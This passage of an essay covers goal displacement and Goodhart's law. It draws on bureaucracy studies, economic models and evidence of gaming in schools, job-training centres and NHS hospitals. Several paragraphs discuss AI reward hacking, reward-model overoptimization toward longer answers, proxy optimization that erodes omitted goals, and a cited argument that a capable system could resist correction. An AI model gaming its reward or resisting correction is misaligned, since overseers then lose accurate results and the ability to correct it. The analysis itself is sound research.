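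An observer could still tell Merton's official from Blau's by how they behave. Merton's official has come to value the rule, so he should resist a new procedure even if it works better. Blau's interviewer usually has no attachment to the count, and will change his methods soon after the office starts counting something else. Merton's official is also worst at dealing with unusual cases, such as Balchen's, while Blau's interviewer can be quite inventive with one if it promises a quick result. The interviewer neglects difficult cases, including ordinary ones that everyone foresaw, because they take too much time for one more mark on the record.

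Reformers therefore need to know whether an official is attached to the rule or is working to improve a count. Rewriting the rule to cover polar pilots would help an official who is attached to it. Without that change, the official would need permission to depart from the rule and perhaps some persuasion that doing so was not wrong. Rewriting the rule would make no difference to an official who is working to improve a count, but a better count might redirect that official within a month.

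### When an organization outgrows its goals

Besides displacement, Blau described a succession of goals, in which reaching one objective leads an organization to take up a more ultimate one. His example was a union that wins the right to bargain collectively and then uses it to demand pensions.

This is close to the reverse of means-ends inversion. Collective bargaining was the union's goal for a time, but once the union had secured it, it became a means to something its members wanted more. If the leaders had instead treated bargaining as an end in itself, and protected their place in it by making no demands, they would have repeated the pattern Michels described in the German Social Democrats.

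Blau's emphasis on insecurity suggests one reason why some organizations retreat from their goals while others expand them. Michels's party faced powerful enemies, whereas a union with a secure legal position can risk asking for more. But expansion does not prove that officials still care about the organization's purpose, because they may like new goals for the budgets and jobs that come with them. A better test is whether the new goal serves the people for whom the organization exists, which an outsider can often judge more easily than the officials' motives.

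### Ridgway on adding more measures

The employment office tried to fix a bad measure by adding others. In "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements", Ridgway examined whether that works in general. He divided measurement into three types: a single measure, several separate measures, and a composite that combines several into one score.

People judged by a single measure put less effort into the work it leaves out. Ridgway's cases included the hurried interviewers, the investigators' quota, and factory managers who set monthly production records by neglecting repairs and maintenance. The managers did produce more in those months, but the neglect reduced output later.

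Several measures cover more of the job than one does. In 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker recommended that firms look at a range of results, from profitability and innovation to worker attitudes and public responsibility. Ridgway objected, as Martin explains, that this leaves each employee to judge the trade-offs. If more innovation means less profit this year, the list gives a manager no way to decide whether to go ahead. A manager under pressure to improve one figure may quietly let another worsen.

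A composite score addresses that objection by giving each measure an explicit weight and adding or averaging the results. Anyone who lets one figure slip loses points, so they gain less by shifting effort to another. But someone has to choose the weights, and mistakes in them affect everyone. Suppose an employment office gave one point for an interview and five for a placement. If placing a difficult client took as long as ten interviews, an interviewer who wanted points would still hold interviews instead.

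Ridgway described two composite measures. The American Institute of Management used one to rank the managements of corporations. He mentioned no trouble with it, but it was an outside rating, not a way of running a company. The Air Force used one internally, and it caused tension, low morale, hostility between crews and distorted communication. One bad case does not show that composites always fail. Ridgway concluded modestly that people understood too little about how measurement affects behavior, and he asked for more research.

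He also warned that a measure can redirect effort even when nobody intends it as a target. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, a summary of the article, highlights his point that people are likely to treat a figure introduced purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. Blau's interviewers seem to support this, since seeing how they compared with others led them to improve without orders from above. But supervisors also used those figures in evaluations, so the case cannot show what effect publishing them alone would have had.

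### Kerr on rewards

The management scholar Steven Kerr put more weight on rewards than on measurement. His article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975) collects cases in which organizations reward one behavior while hoping for another. Universities hope for good teaching but promote people for research. The director of an orphanage has a reason to make adoption difficult when its budget and staff depend on the number of children living there, even if nobody has announced a target for that number.

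One of his cases shows how a measure can miss one of two kinds of error. An insurance company wanted its staff to pay claims accurately, so it tracked returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers who were underpaid complained, but those who were overpaid seldom did. The staff's working principle became "when in doubt, pay it out". They could follow it without deceiving anyone or forgetting what accuracy meant, because the company's measure made overpaying safer for them than underpaying.

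Kerr offered several explanations for such arrangements. Managers like objective criteria and overemphasize behavior that is easy to see. They may also be hypocrites who get what they want while claiming to want something nobler. This last possibility makes goal displacement harder to diagnose. If a university's leaders never cared much about teaching, professors who neglect their students have correctly identified the working goal rather than departed from it.

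His remedy was to find out what the organization currently rewards and then change it. That is sensible where the desired behavior is visible enough to reward, but much of the work in Blau's agencies was too hard to observe. A supervisor could count placements but would find it much harder to tell whether an interviewer had done everything possible for a client who remained unemployed. Removing the rewards might reduce the temptation to pursue easy placements, but it would also lose some of the productivity and impartiality that Blau credited to the records.

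## Goodhart's law: why a measure parts from its goal under pressure

The interviewers Blau studied neglected difficult clients because their superiors counted placements. Goodhart's law covers this case and also some in which nobody neglects anything. It began as a remark about British monetary policy, and economists and mathematicians have since distinguished several mechanisms behind it. Under some of them, trying harder to improve the measure still brings an organization closer to its goal, while under others it does damage.

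### From a footnote to a proverb

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when British economists disagreed about whether the public's demand for money moved predictably with incomes and interest rates. If it did, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates and drop its direct limits on bank lending. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that his estimates showed a fairly stable relationship for both a narrow measure of money and a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used his work as one argument for lifting the limits, which it did in 1971.

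Within a couple of years the relationship for £M3 broke down. Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates implied. Goodhart attributes much of this to the banks, which now competed for large deposits by offering higher interest rates. At one point some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back into a bank. The relationship for the narrow measure remained stable. Goodhart noticed that abroad, too, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank preferred.

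Goodhart put this observation in a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. The footnote said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a short first-person account, he calls this a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. He thinks it captures the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's point that people change their behavior when policy changes. But he considers his law somewhat more general, because the authorities have incentives too. After setting a target, they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate so they can claim success.

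The American psychologist Donald Campbell published a similar law, usually dated to 1979, about the statistics governments use to judge social programs. The more people rely on an indicator for decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". According to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), Campbell arguably came first. One of his examples was Chicago, where officials guarded the vote with elaborate precautions and the census with very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, since votes had always decided who got jobs and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

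The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*). Her article, *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), is about the audit of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin.

These three statements differ. Goodhart says only that a relationship between two quantities, such as money and incomes, tends to collapse. Campbell treats the problem as a matter of degree and adds that the activity suffers along with the statistic. Strathern's version leaves out "tend to" and the second quantity, which makes it easy to remember but too strong. It does not fit even Goodhart's own case very well. £M3 became an unreliable guide to incomes in 1972 and 1973, but the British government published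 its first numerical money targets only during the sterling crisis of 1976.

Dan Davies, a writer on economics and management, gives counterexamples to Goodhart's law in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections also remains a good measure for people trying to eliminate smallpox. Davies reads the law as advice to target the thing one cares about instead of something that merely moves with it. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he adds that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which introduced modern inflation targeting, so Goodhart can hardly have opposed targets in general.

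Davies's advice is sound where someone can observe the goal. Enforcement agencies often cannot, which is why the police chief counted tickets. Davies also does not mention that the thermostat's limited options are an advantage, since it can only switch the heating on or off. If it could search thousands of actions for the one that raised its reading fastest, it might warm the sensor and leave the room cold.

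### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. How much this matters depends on the optimization pressure, or how hard someone searches for actions that score well on the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, which often occur together.

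Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form. Suppose a welfare agency promotes the caseworkers who score highest on an exam. The scores reflect both skill and luck, so the top scorers are on average more skilled and luckier than their colleagues. They will probably do the new job well, though not as well as their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

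Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing a measure pushes it outside the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Inspectors who make ten visits a week may find more hazards than those who make five, but a manager who demands forty will get visits too short to find anything. Sometimes the original analysis was too simple, and a curve looked like a straight line because nobody had seen enough of it. Sometimes a different process takes over past a certain point, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), consider this kind harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change is sharp.

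In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but improving the proxy does not advance the goal. Careful caseworkers tend to keep complete files and make good decisions. If the agency orders everyone to complete their files, careless caseworkers will hand in complete files and go on making bad decisions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same problem in language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a program that learns to grade answers may give longer ones higher grades, and selecting for high grades then produces longer answers that are no better. The crudest version is to alter the record itself, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything.

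Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. That party may know which measure the regulator uses and prepare for it. For example, a factory owner who expects inspectors to look at accident reports may discourage workers from filing them. The regulator may also create the problem by rewarding results on the measure. This is called the "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Blau's investigators, who filled their monthly quota with easy but genuine cases, are a milder example.

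Goodhart's example doesn't fit neatly into any one of these. The Bank of England changed the causal structure when it lifted the limits on lending. The banks then reacted, but they were trying to win customers, not to undermine a statistic.

The distinctions are useful mainly for choosing a remedy. A longer exam would reduce the effect of luck on the caseworkers' scores, but a more accurate count of complete files would not improve the careless caseworkers' decisions.

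### How far to trust a high score

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let G be an interviewer's true skill at finding people jobs and M be her recorded score, both measured from the average, so that zero means an average interviewer. Suppose that

M = G + noise,

where the noise is luck that has nothing to do with skill, and both skill and noise follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. The best estimate of the skill of someone who scored m is then

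E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill. Luck and skill are independent, so their variances add up to the variance of the scores.

If skill and luck have equal variance, skill accounts for half the variance in scores, and a score of 2 predicts a skill of 1. If luck has three times the variance of skill, skill accounts for only a quarter, and the same score predicts a skill of only 0.5.

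With equal variances, a score of 4 predicts a skill of 2. The gap between score and skill has grown from 1 to 2, but the interviewer who scored 4 is still a better choice than the one who scored 2. A more selective office will pick better people, even though their skill will fall further short of their scores.

Demski and Garrabrant think regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to overcome, because the office can use Bayes's rule to calculate how much to discount each score. If every score is equally noisy, the discount lowers the estimates without changing the ranking. If some scores are noisier than others, the ranking can change. Suppose one interviewer has scored 3 over a few weeks, where the variance due to luck is three times the variance due to skill. Another has scored 2 over a longer period, where the two variances are equal. Their estimated skill is 0.75 and 1 respectively, so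 the office should promote the second.

### Rare, enormous errors

This fairly reassuring result depends on the shape of the bell curve. A normally distributed quantity with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 2 about once in 44 draws, but exceeds 4 only about once in 32,000. Very large errors are so rare that a very high score usually reflects some real skill.

Other distributions have thicker tails, meaning extreme values are less rare. In a power law, doubling the size of an error always divides its probability by the same factor, which might be only four. When errors follow a power law and skill follows a bell curve, an extremely high score is most likely the result of an extremely large error.

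Stricter selection on a measure can favor errors in the measure over true quality. Suppose a ministry ranks 10,000 offices by a recorded score. True quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the records are perfect except at ten randomly chosen offices, where a typing error has added 10 points. If the ministry rewards the top 1,000 offices, their average quality is about 1.7, because ten errors barely affect the average of so many offices. If it rewards only the top ten, it will almost certainly pick the ten offices with typing errors, whose average quality is about 0, the same as it would expect from choosing ten offices at random.

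El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze the same basic model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, they find only a very weak Goodhart's law. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, they find a strong one, in which higher scores among the top scorers go with lower values of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent. The "benign" case occurs when the goal has the thicker tail. For example, if a few offices are a hundred times better than the rest, an extremely high score probably belongs to one of them, so the ministry should keep looking for high scores.

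Independent errors can do only limited harm. Whatever the errors' distribution, a better office is at least as likely to pass a given cutoff as a worse one, so the offices that pass are, on average, no worse than offices picked at random. Large random errors can make selection useless, as they did for the ministry, but selection does worse than picking at random only if achieving high scores harms the goal.

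### When the measure competes with the goal

In most offices, time spent on what superiors count is time taken from something else. "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models this trade-off. A worker divides her effort between several tasks. Her employer cannot see the effort, only imperfect signs of the results, and pays her a salary plus a bonus tied to each sign. The worker dislikes risk, and effort on one task makes effort on the others harder for her.

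A police officer might ticket speeding drivers and also walk children across the road, and find an hour of either equally tiring. Her chief can count tickets but cannot observe how well she looks after the children. If she earns a bonus for tickets and nothing for the crossing, she will spend all her time ticketing, because she earns more for the same effort. If she earns no bonus for either, she has no financial reason to prefer one and may well divide her time as the chief asks.

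Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the best bonus for a task depends on how well the employer can measure the worker's other tasks. Even if the ticket count were perfectly accurate, the chief might do best to pay a flat salary. This result assumes that the town needs both tasks done and that the officer will do some work without a bonus. Their model also supports dividing the jobs, so that one officer writes tickets for a bonus and another minds the crossing on a salary.

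This is more precise than Kerr's advice to change the rewards, since it explains why rewarding nothing can be better than rewarding only what is easy to count. An organization that offers no bonus loses whatever extra effort one would have brought.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract. The designer and the drafter both have to translate their goals into terms that can govern another's behavior, and both leave things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented in 2020) examines how much harm the omissions do. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes some of these attributes and omits at least one. The machine then keeps raising its score on the proxy for as long as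 it can.

A machine that optimizes a proxy can raise its score by taking resources from whatever the proxy omits, so it keeps reducing the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out the conditions under which this lowers the overall well-being of the person it serves without limit, however sensible the proxy looked at the start.

As an illustration, again with invented numbers, an agency has 100 staff hours to divide between speed and accuracy. The value of its work is the natural logarithm of the hours spent on speed plus the natural logarithm of the hours on accuracy, so each extra hour on either adds less than the one before. The agency starts with 20 hours on speed and is told to maximize speed.

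| Hours on speed | Hours on accuracy | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

At first the target improves the agency's work, because the agency was too slow. After the halfway point, more speed makes the work worse, and its value falls without limit as the hours spent on accuracy approach zero. The early results alone would make the target look successful.

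In the model, the loss is unlimited only under conditions that real agencies may not meet. The omitted attribute has to compete with the measured one, and losing the last of it has to be disastrous. In many offices, the damage is limited. The optimizer also has to keep pushing the measure up, whereas a human manager would probably get tired or embarrassed and stop well before the last line of the table.

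The outcome changes if the person can update the proxy. In the example, the agency's head could ask for speed until the hours were evenly split, see that accuracy had become the greater need, and change the target. This works only if the head notices what is being neglected and the agency doesn't shift too far between reviews. Blau's employment office did roughly this when it revised its measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show gains from a proxy that refers to the full state of the world, for example by penalizing changes in anything the person forgot to mention.

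A proxy can also go wrong by giving a little credit for a means as well as the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a reward with this flaw, which is close to a mathematical version of means-ends inversion. In its main example, an agent can earn a large reward by reaching its final goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The flawed reward also gives the agent one-twentieth as much for every period it spends at an intermediate stage. If each attempt at the final goal takes 100 periods, pursuing it earns an average of one-hundredth of the large reward per period, so the agent does five times better by staying at the intermediate stage forever. A caseworker who got a small credit for every day a file stayed in good order, and a large one for closing it, could face the same choice. The example is artificial, but it shows that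 a small mistake in the reward can matter a great deal if the agent can benefit from it continually.

### The case for a limit on optimization

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the results about tails to argue that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on how far they optimize their systems. They reason that some difference between goal and proxy is certain. Training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its stated objective, because data, model and computing time are finite. The stated objective also never fully captures what the developer wants.

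The strong form of Goodhart's law holds only if the difference between goal and proxy has a thick enough tail compared with the goal. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only specific families of distributions, and that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. They argue that the bad case is a plausible default, since human preferences are complicated and the proxy leaves open many directions in which the error can grow.

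That is a reason for worry but far from a proof, because developers who cannot know the shape of the tail also cannot know that it is thick. The theorems also model optimization as selecting an ever smaller top fraction of a population of possible systems, and how closely real training resembles this is an open question.

The argument also assumes that developers, unlike the head of the imaginary agency, could not stop when things got worse. Maier and colleagues think developers might not get the chance, because a capable system could resist correction. This relies on the contested claim that systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Without that claim, the case for a fixed limit is much weaker and the case for frequent checks is stronger.

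The proposal is also hard to apply. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting a model's capacity. But nobody can say how large the margin should be if they can't locate the breaking point in advance. The argument still supports caution about optimizing hard for a goal that no one can check.

### Who is searching for a high score?

These results depend on optimization, and an enforcer that applies a rule literally is not optimizing, however strict it is. The speed camera outside the school doesn't compare possible actions, try new positions or learn which ones bring in more fines, so it will repeat the same mistakes without searching for more.

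A rule can, however, select people. If an agency admits everyone who scores at least 70 on a test, the people it admits will have been luckier than average, and the regressional effect applies to them even if a rules engine checks the scores. But the selection pressure comes from whoever set the cutoff at 70, not from the engine.

The same distinction separates Merton's official from Blau's. Goodhart's law doesn't apply to Merton's clerk, who reveres the rule itself and gains nothing by finding more people to refuse. It does apply to Blau's investigator, who searches his files for quick cases to meet a quota. Raising that quota would make his choice of cases worse.

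With any automated enforcer, it helps to find out who, if anyone, is searching for high scores. The enforcer itself may be doing so if its developers trained it to maximize a score, in which case reward hacking is a risk.

The people who own or build the machine may also do the searching. A town that needs money can move its speed camera to the downhill stretch where the most drivers exceed the limit, then check the revenue and move it again. The camera still applies the rule exactly, but the town optimizes the count by choosing where to put it.

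Finally, the people subject to a rule may look for ways to meet the measure without serving its goal. Drivers who learn where a speed camera stands can brake just before it and speed up again beside the school gate. Every car then passes the camera legally, so the town's recorded compliance improves while the street stays as dangerous as it was.

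## What targets did in public services and one-party states

Blau's offices and Ridgway's factories are good evidence that people sometimes pursue a count at the expense of its purpose, but there are too few of them to show how much harm this does. In the 1990s and 2000s, governments tied money, jobs and public embarrassment to test scores, job placements and hospital waiting times. Economists could then compare hundreds of schools and hospitals before and after a target took effect. They found some serious damage, but also targets that largely did what their designers hoped.

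### False reports and misdirected effort

From 2002, English ambulance services came under heavy pressure to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. A service that kept missing the target could record an eight-and-a-half-minute response as just under eight minutes. This is false reporting, which changes the record but not the patient's wait. The service could also move its depots from the countryside into towns, where it could reach more callers in time. The recorded times would then be accurate, but people in villages would wait longer. This is misdirected effort, meaning real work that improves a figure without serving its purpose.

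Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collect evidence that ambulance services altered their response times and moved their depots. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts, the public bodies that ran the services, had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses falls fairly smoothly as response time increases, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes. The evidence about depots consists only of allegations, though Bevan and Hood call them strong.

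False reports can do harm even though they leave the service itself unchanged. In their chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke argue that an organization can discount inflated figures if it knows how much its staff inflate them. If it doesn't know, it will misread its own results and may reward whoever inflates the figures most.

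An auditor can expose a false report by checking it against another source. Misdirected effort is harder to catch because the figures are correct. Someone has to look at what the target leaves out, such as the villages.

### How many teachers cheat?

The best estimate of false reporting comes from *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003). The study uses Chicago public school students' answers to every question on a multiple-choice reading and math test between 1993 and 2000. The sample covers grades three to seven and more than 40,000 classrooms, counting each classroom once a year.

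Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating by teachers or administrators. One was a jump in a class's scores followed by a fall the next year, as would happen if the students had not learned more. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a whole class of weak students giving the same correct answers to the hardest questions. In most classrooms, the two signs were only weakly related. But among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, sudden jumps were much more common than this weak relationship predicted. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, and estimated that cheating occurred in 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year.

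This estimate is probably too low. When Jacob and Levitt altered answer sheets themselves, changing six answers for half of a class, their method caught fewer than 60 percent of the cases. It also cannot detect a teacher who gives students extra time. It wrongly flagged a simulated excellent teacher who raised scores by the same amount only about 2 percent of the time.

In spring 2002, the school system let the researchers test the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the regular exam. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, about twice the city average. On the retest, only 12.6 points of that gain remained. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns had gained 20.6 points, and their gain on the retest was 21.1. It is hard to think of an explanation other than cheating.

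Cheating also increased with the pressure on schools. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their students reached national norms in reading, and it soon began holding back students in some grades who failed the test. In a class whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, the two policies together raised the rate of cheating on a given subject by about 1.1 percentage points, a large increase given that the average rate was 1.1 percent under the strict definition Jacob and Levitt used here. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

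Changing students' answers is closer to corruption than to goal displacement, and it may not be the teacher's own idea. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of elementary schools in Georgia, concludes that large cheating scandals tend to arise when people higher up in the school bureaucracy start deciding to break the rules. A superintendent involved in the cheating is unlikely to investigate it.

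### Leaving people out of the count

A school can also raise its average without falsifying scores, by keeping weak students from taking the test. In the 1990s, Texas rated schools mainly by the share of their students who passed a state exam, and schools could exempt some students with disabilities or limited English from it. In their article on goal displacement, Bohte and Meier treated these exemptions as a possible form of organizational cheating and examined why some districts used them more than others.

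The problem with this approach is that an exemption can be proper. A district that exempts many students may be protecting its rating, or it may have many students for whom the exam makes no sense. According to Education Week (2000), a report for an Austin newspaper faced the same problem and concluded that more research was needed to determine whether exemptions had caused schools' ratings to rise.

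Better evidence came from a 1999 reform in which Texas began counting the scores of all special education students toward a school's rating. Until then, these scores had not counted, which gave schools a reason to classify weak students as disabled. The reform put the most pressure on schools with many special education students, so Choi, in *Included To Be Excluded*, compared them with schools that had few, before and after the change.

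For every additional ten percentage points of students in special education, the share of those students who took the exam fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Schools first exempted the students with the lowest past scores. Choi also followed the students into adulthood. At high schools, the same ten-point difference lowered special education students' graduation rate by 0.7 percentage points and their employment rate in their late twenties by 1.2 points.

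The state wanted schools to pay attention to these students, but counting their scores gave schools a reason to exempt them from the exam. In 2001 Texas banned most of the exemptions. But it also introduced an alternative test for special education students and left the results out of the ratings, so schools moved their weakest students to that test.

Choi's paper is a draft, and its estimates assume that the two groups of schools would have changed in the same way without the reform. It also covers only the students schools had most reason to exclude. Choi cites other research that found school accountability in Texas had good long-term effects on students in general. Both findings could be true, in which case the ratings helped most students partly at the expense of those who needed the most help.

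Even the gains in test scores are open to doubt. Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, studied a large urban district where elementary schools disproportionately excluded low achievers from the state exam. Scores on that exam rose, but a second test, which had no consequences for the schools, did not show the gains.

### Whom to train and when to count them

The Job Training Partnership Act funded local centers that trained disadvantaged Americans for work in the 1980s and 1990s. For much of this time, a center earned bonuses partly according to how many of its trainees had a job on the day it closed their files. The center could choose that day, up to 90 days after the training ended. Its best strategy was to close the file at once if a trainee had a job, and otherwise to wait until they found one or the 90 days ran out.

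Courty and Marschke estimate that choosing the day on which trainees' employment was measured raised the centers' employment rate from 47.0 percent to 58.3 percent. The centers didn't have to report anything false, since every trainee counted as employed had a job on the chosen day, but the rate exaggerated how many had one when they finished training.

Centers also adjusted their figures at the end of the year. In an invented example, a center needs an employment rate of 60 percent to earn its bonus. It has closed 100 files, 66 of them for people with jobs, and has 20 more files open for trainees who have finished but are still out of work. It can close ten of these and still earn the bonus, because 66 out of 110 is exactly 60 percent, and it will carry the other ten over to next year. If only 55 of the 100 had jobs, the center would miss the bonus anyway, so it would close all 20 files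 to keep them out of next year's figures. Courty and Marschke found that real centers followed this pattern.

They also concluded, in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), that the maneuvering did harm because it took resources away from training. Trainees' earnings rose less at the centers that manipulated dates the most, though this could mean that badly run centers both manipulate dates and train people poorly. The benefit was also smaller for people trained in June, the last month of the program year, when centers were more likely to cut training short. This is better evidence because comparing months does not depend on some centers being worse than others.

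The bonuses rewarded centers for how many trainees had jobs and how much they earned, whether or not the training had made any difference. This also gave centers a reason to prefer people who would have found work anyway, which critics called cream skimming.

The harm done by cream skimming is hard to prove. A researcher has to show that the clients a center prefers benefit less from training than the ones it turns away, and nobody can observe what the rejected applicants would have gained. James Heckman and Jeffrey Smith, in another chapter of the book, concluded that cream skimming was an important feature of the program. But eligibility rules, people's own choices and their knowledge of the program also affected who took part, so comparing the trainees with everyone in need would overstate how much the centers skimmed.

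Latimore's *Social Services in the Iron Cage* (1979) describes how staff turned clients away at a youth employment agency that had long specialized in helping young offenders and other people who were hard to place. In 1973 the agency accepted its first large contract with placement quotas and penalties. In a sample of its files, 17 percent of clients before the change (6 of 36) never came back after one interview, compared with 41 percent afterward (22 of 54). Counselors had stopped calling clients and holding jobs for them, and now expected clients to keep in touch, which they described as a test of motivation. The clients who failed it tended to be the youngest and least educated.

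The sample is small, and the bad local job market for unskilled workers may explain part of the change. The case is interesting mainly because the counselors were fairly altruistic and had no individual quotas, which the agency had tried and dropped. A target for the whole organization was apparently enough to change whom they helped, without the rivalry that Blau saw among his interviewers.

Incentives can also reduce cream skimming. Courty, Kim and Marschke found that training agencies enrolled more people from particular groups when the rewards for doing so rose. The additional people performed worse than the group's other members, so the agencies were accepting clients they would previously have passed over.

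Better measures are hard to design, however. In the early 1990s, government officials began measuring employment three months after training instead of on the closing day, which seems to have encouraged centers to offer training that raised long-term earnings. Officials also dropped a measure of cost because they thought, correctly, that it discouraged longer courses. Centers then offered more classroom vocational training, a longer kind of course that was the most expensive and raised earnings least.

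The same reforms allowed a nearly direct test of Goodhart's law. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke compared the new measures' correlation with the organization's true goal before and after officials activated them, and found evidence that the correlation had weakened.

### Hospital waits that really fell

In the early 2000s, England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced an unusually harsh system of targets, which Bevan and Hood called "targets and terror". The government gave about 600 health organizations a public rating of up to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. Managers of organizations that did badly risked losing their jobs.

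Long waits for planned operations had troubled the NHS for decades. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes how the government lowered the maximum wait in stages, from 18 months in 2000 to 12 months in 2003 and 18 weeks in 2008. By March 2003, hospitals in England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 percent of patients on the list had waited that long.

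Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the change in waiting times in England with the change in Scotland. According to the University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?*, they concluded that the policy worked. Waits in England fell relative to Scotland, including shorter waits that the government had not targeted. If hospitals had met the target only by making other patients wait longer, the shorter waits should have risen.

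Some hospitals falsified their waiting lists. Auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In spot checks at 41 trusts, they found deliberate misreporting at three and errors of some kind at 19. Dishonesty on this scale matters, but it seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between England and its neighbors.

The evidence on emergency departments is harder to interpret. Hospitals had to admit patients or treat and release them within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) looked for signs that hospitals had gamed this target or neglected other work to meet it. They found large improvements and no evidence of either problem.

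Bevan and Hood list several tricks hospitals used to meet targets. Some brought in extra staff and canceled operations while officials were measuring performance. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls.

These findings are more compatible than they seem. Bevan and Hood admit that evidence of gaming emerged haphazardly, from inquiries and anecdotes. Such evidence proves that some hospitals gamed the targets, but not that most did. Kelman and Friedman looked for effects across hospitals, an approach that may miss misconduct at a few.

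Patient surveys suggest that the improvement was real but smaller than the official figures implied. In 2002–03, 69 percent of patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department, and two years later 77 percent did. The official figure by then was 96 percent. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but they did not share the hospitals' incentive to protect a star rating.

### What the successful targets had in common

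The waiting-time targets covered a large part of what they were meant to improve. A patient who needs a new hip benefits directly from a shorter wait, whereas a child benefits from a higher test score only if she has learned something. But even a good measure can leave out something vital. One hospital really did shorten the wait for new eye appointments, and its figures were accurate, but it met the target by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

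Targets also worked better where the people judged by them had little say over whose results counted. Texas schools could exempt students, and training centers could choose their clients and when their results were measured. Ambulance services decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Hospitals have less control over who is on their waiting lists, although the trusts that adjusted their lists clearly had some.

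Who records the result also matters. Chicago teachers who gave the exam to their own students were about 50 percent more likely to cheat than teachers who swapped classes. Jacob and Levitt thought ordinary safeguards, such as those used for college entrance exams, could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost. These safeguards would not help students whom the school had kept out of the exam.

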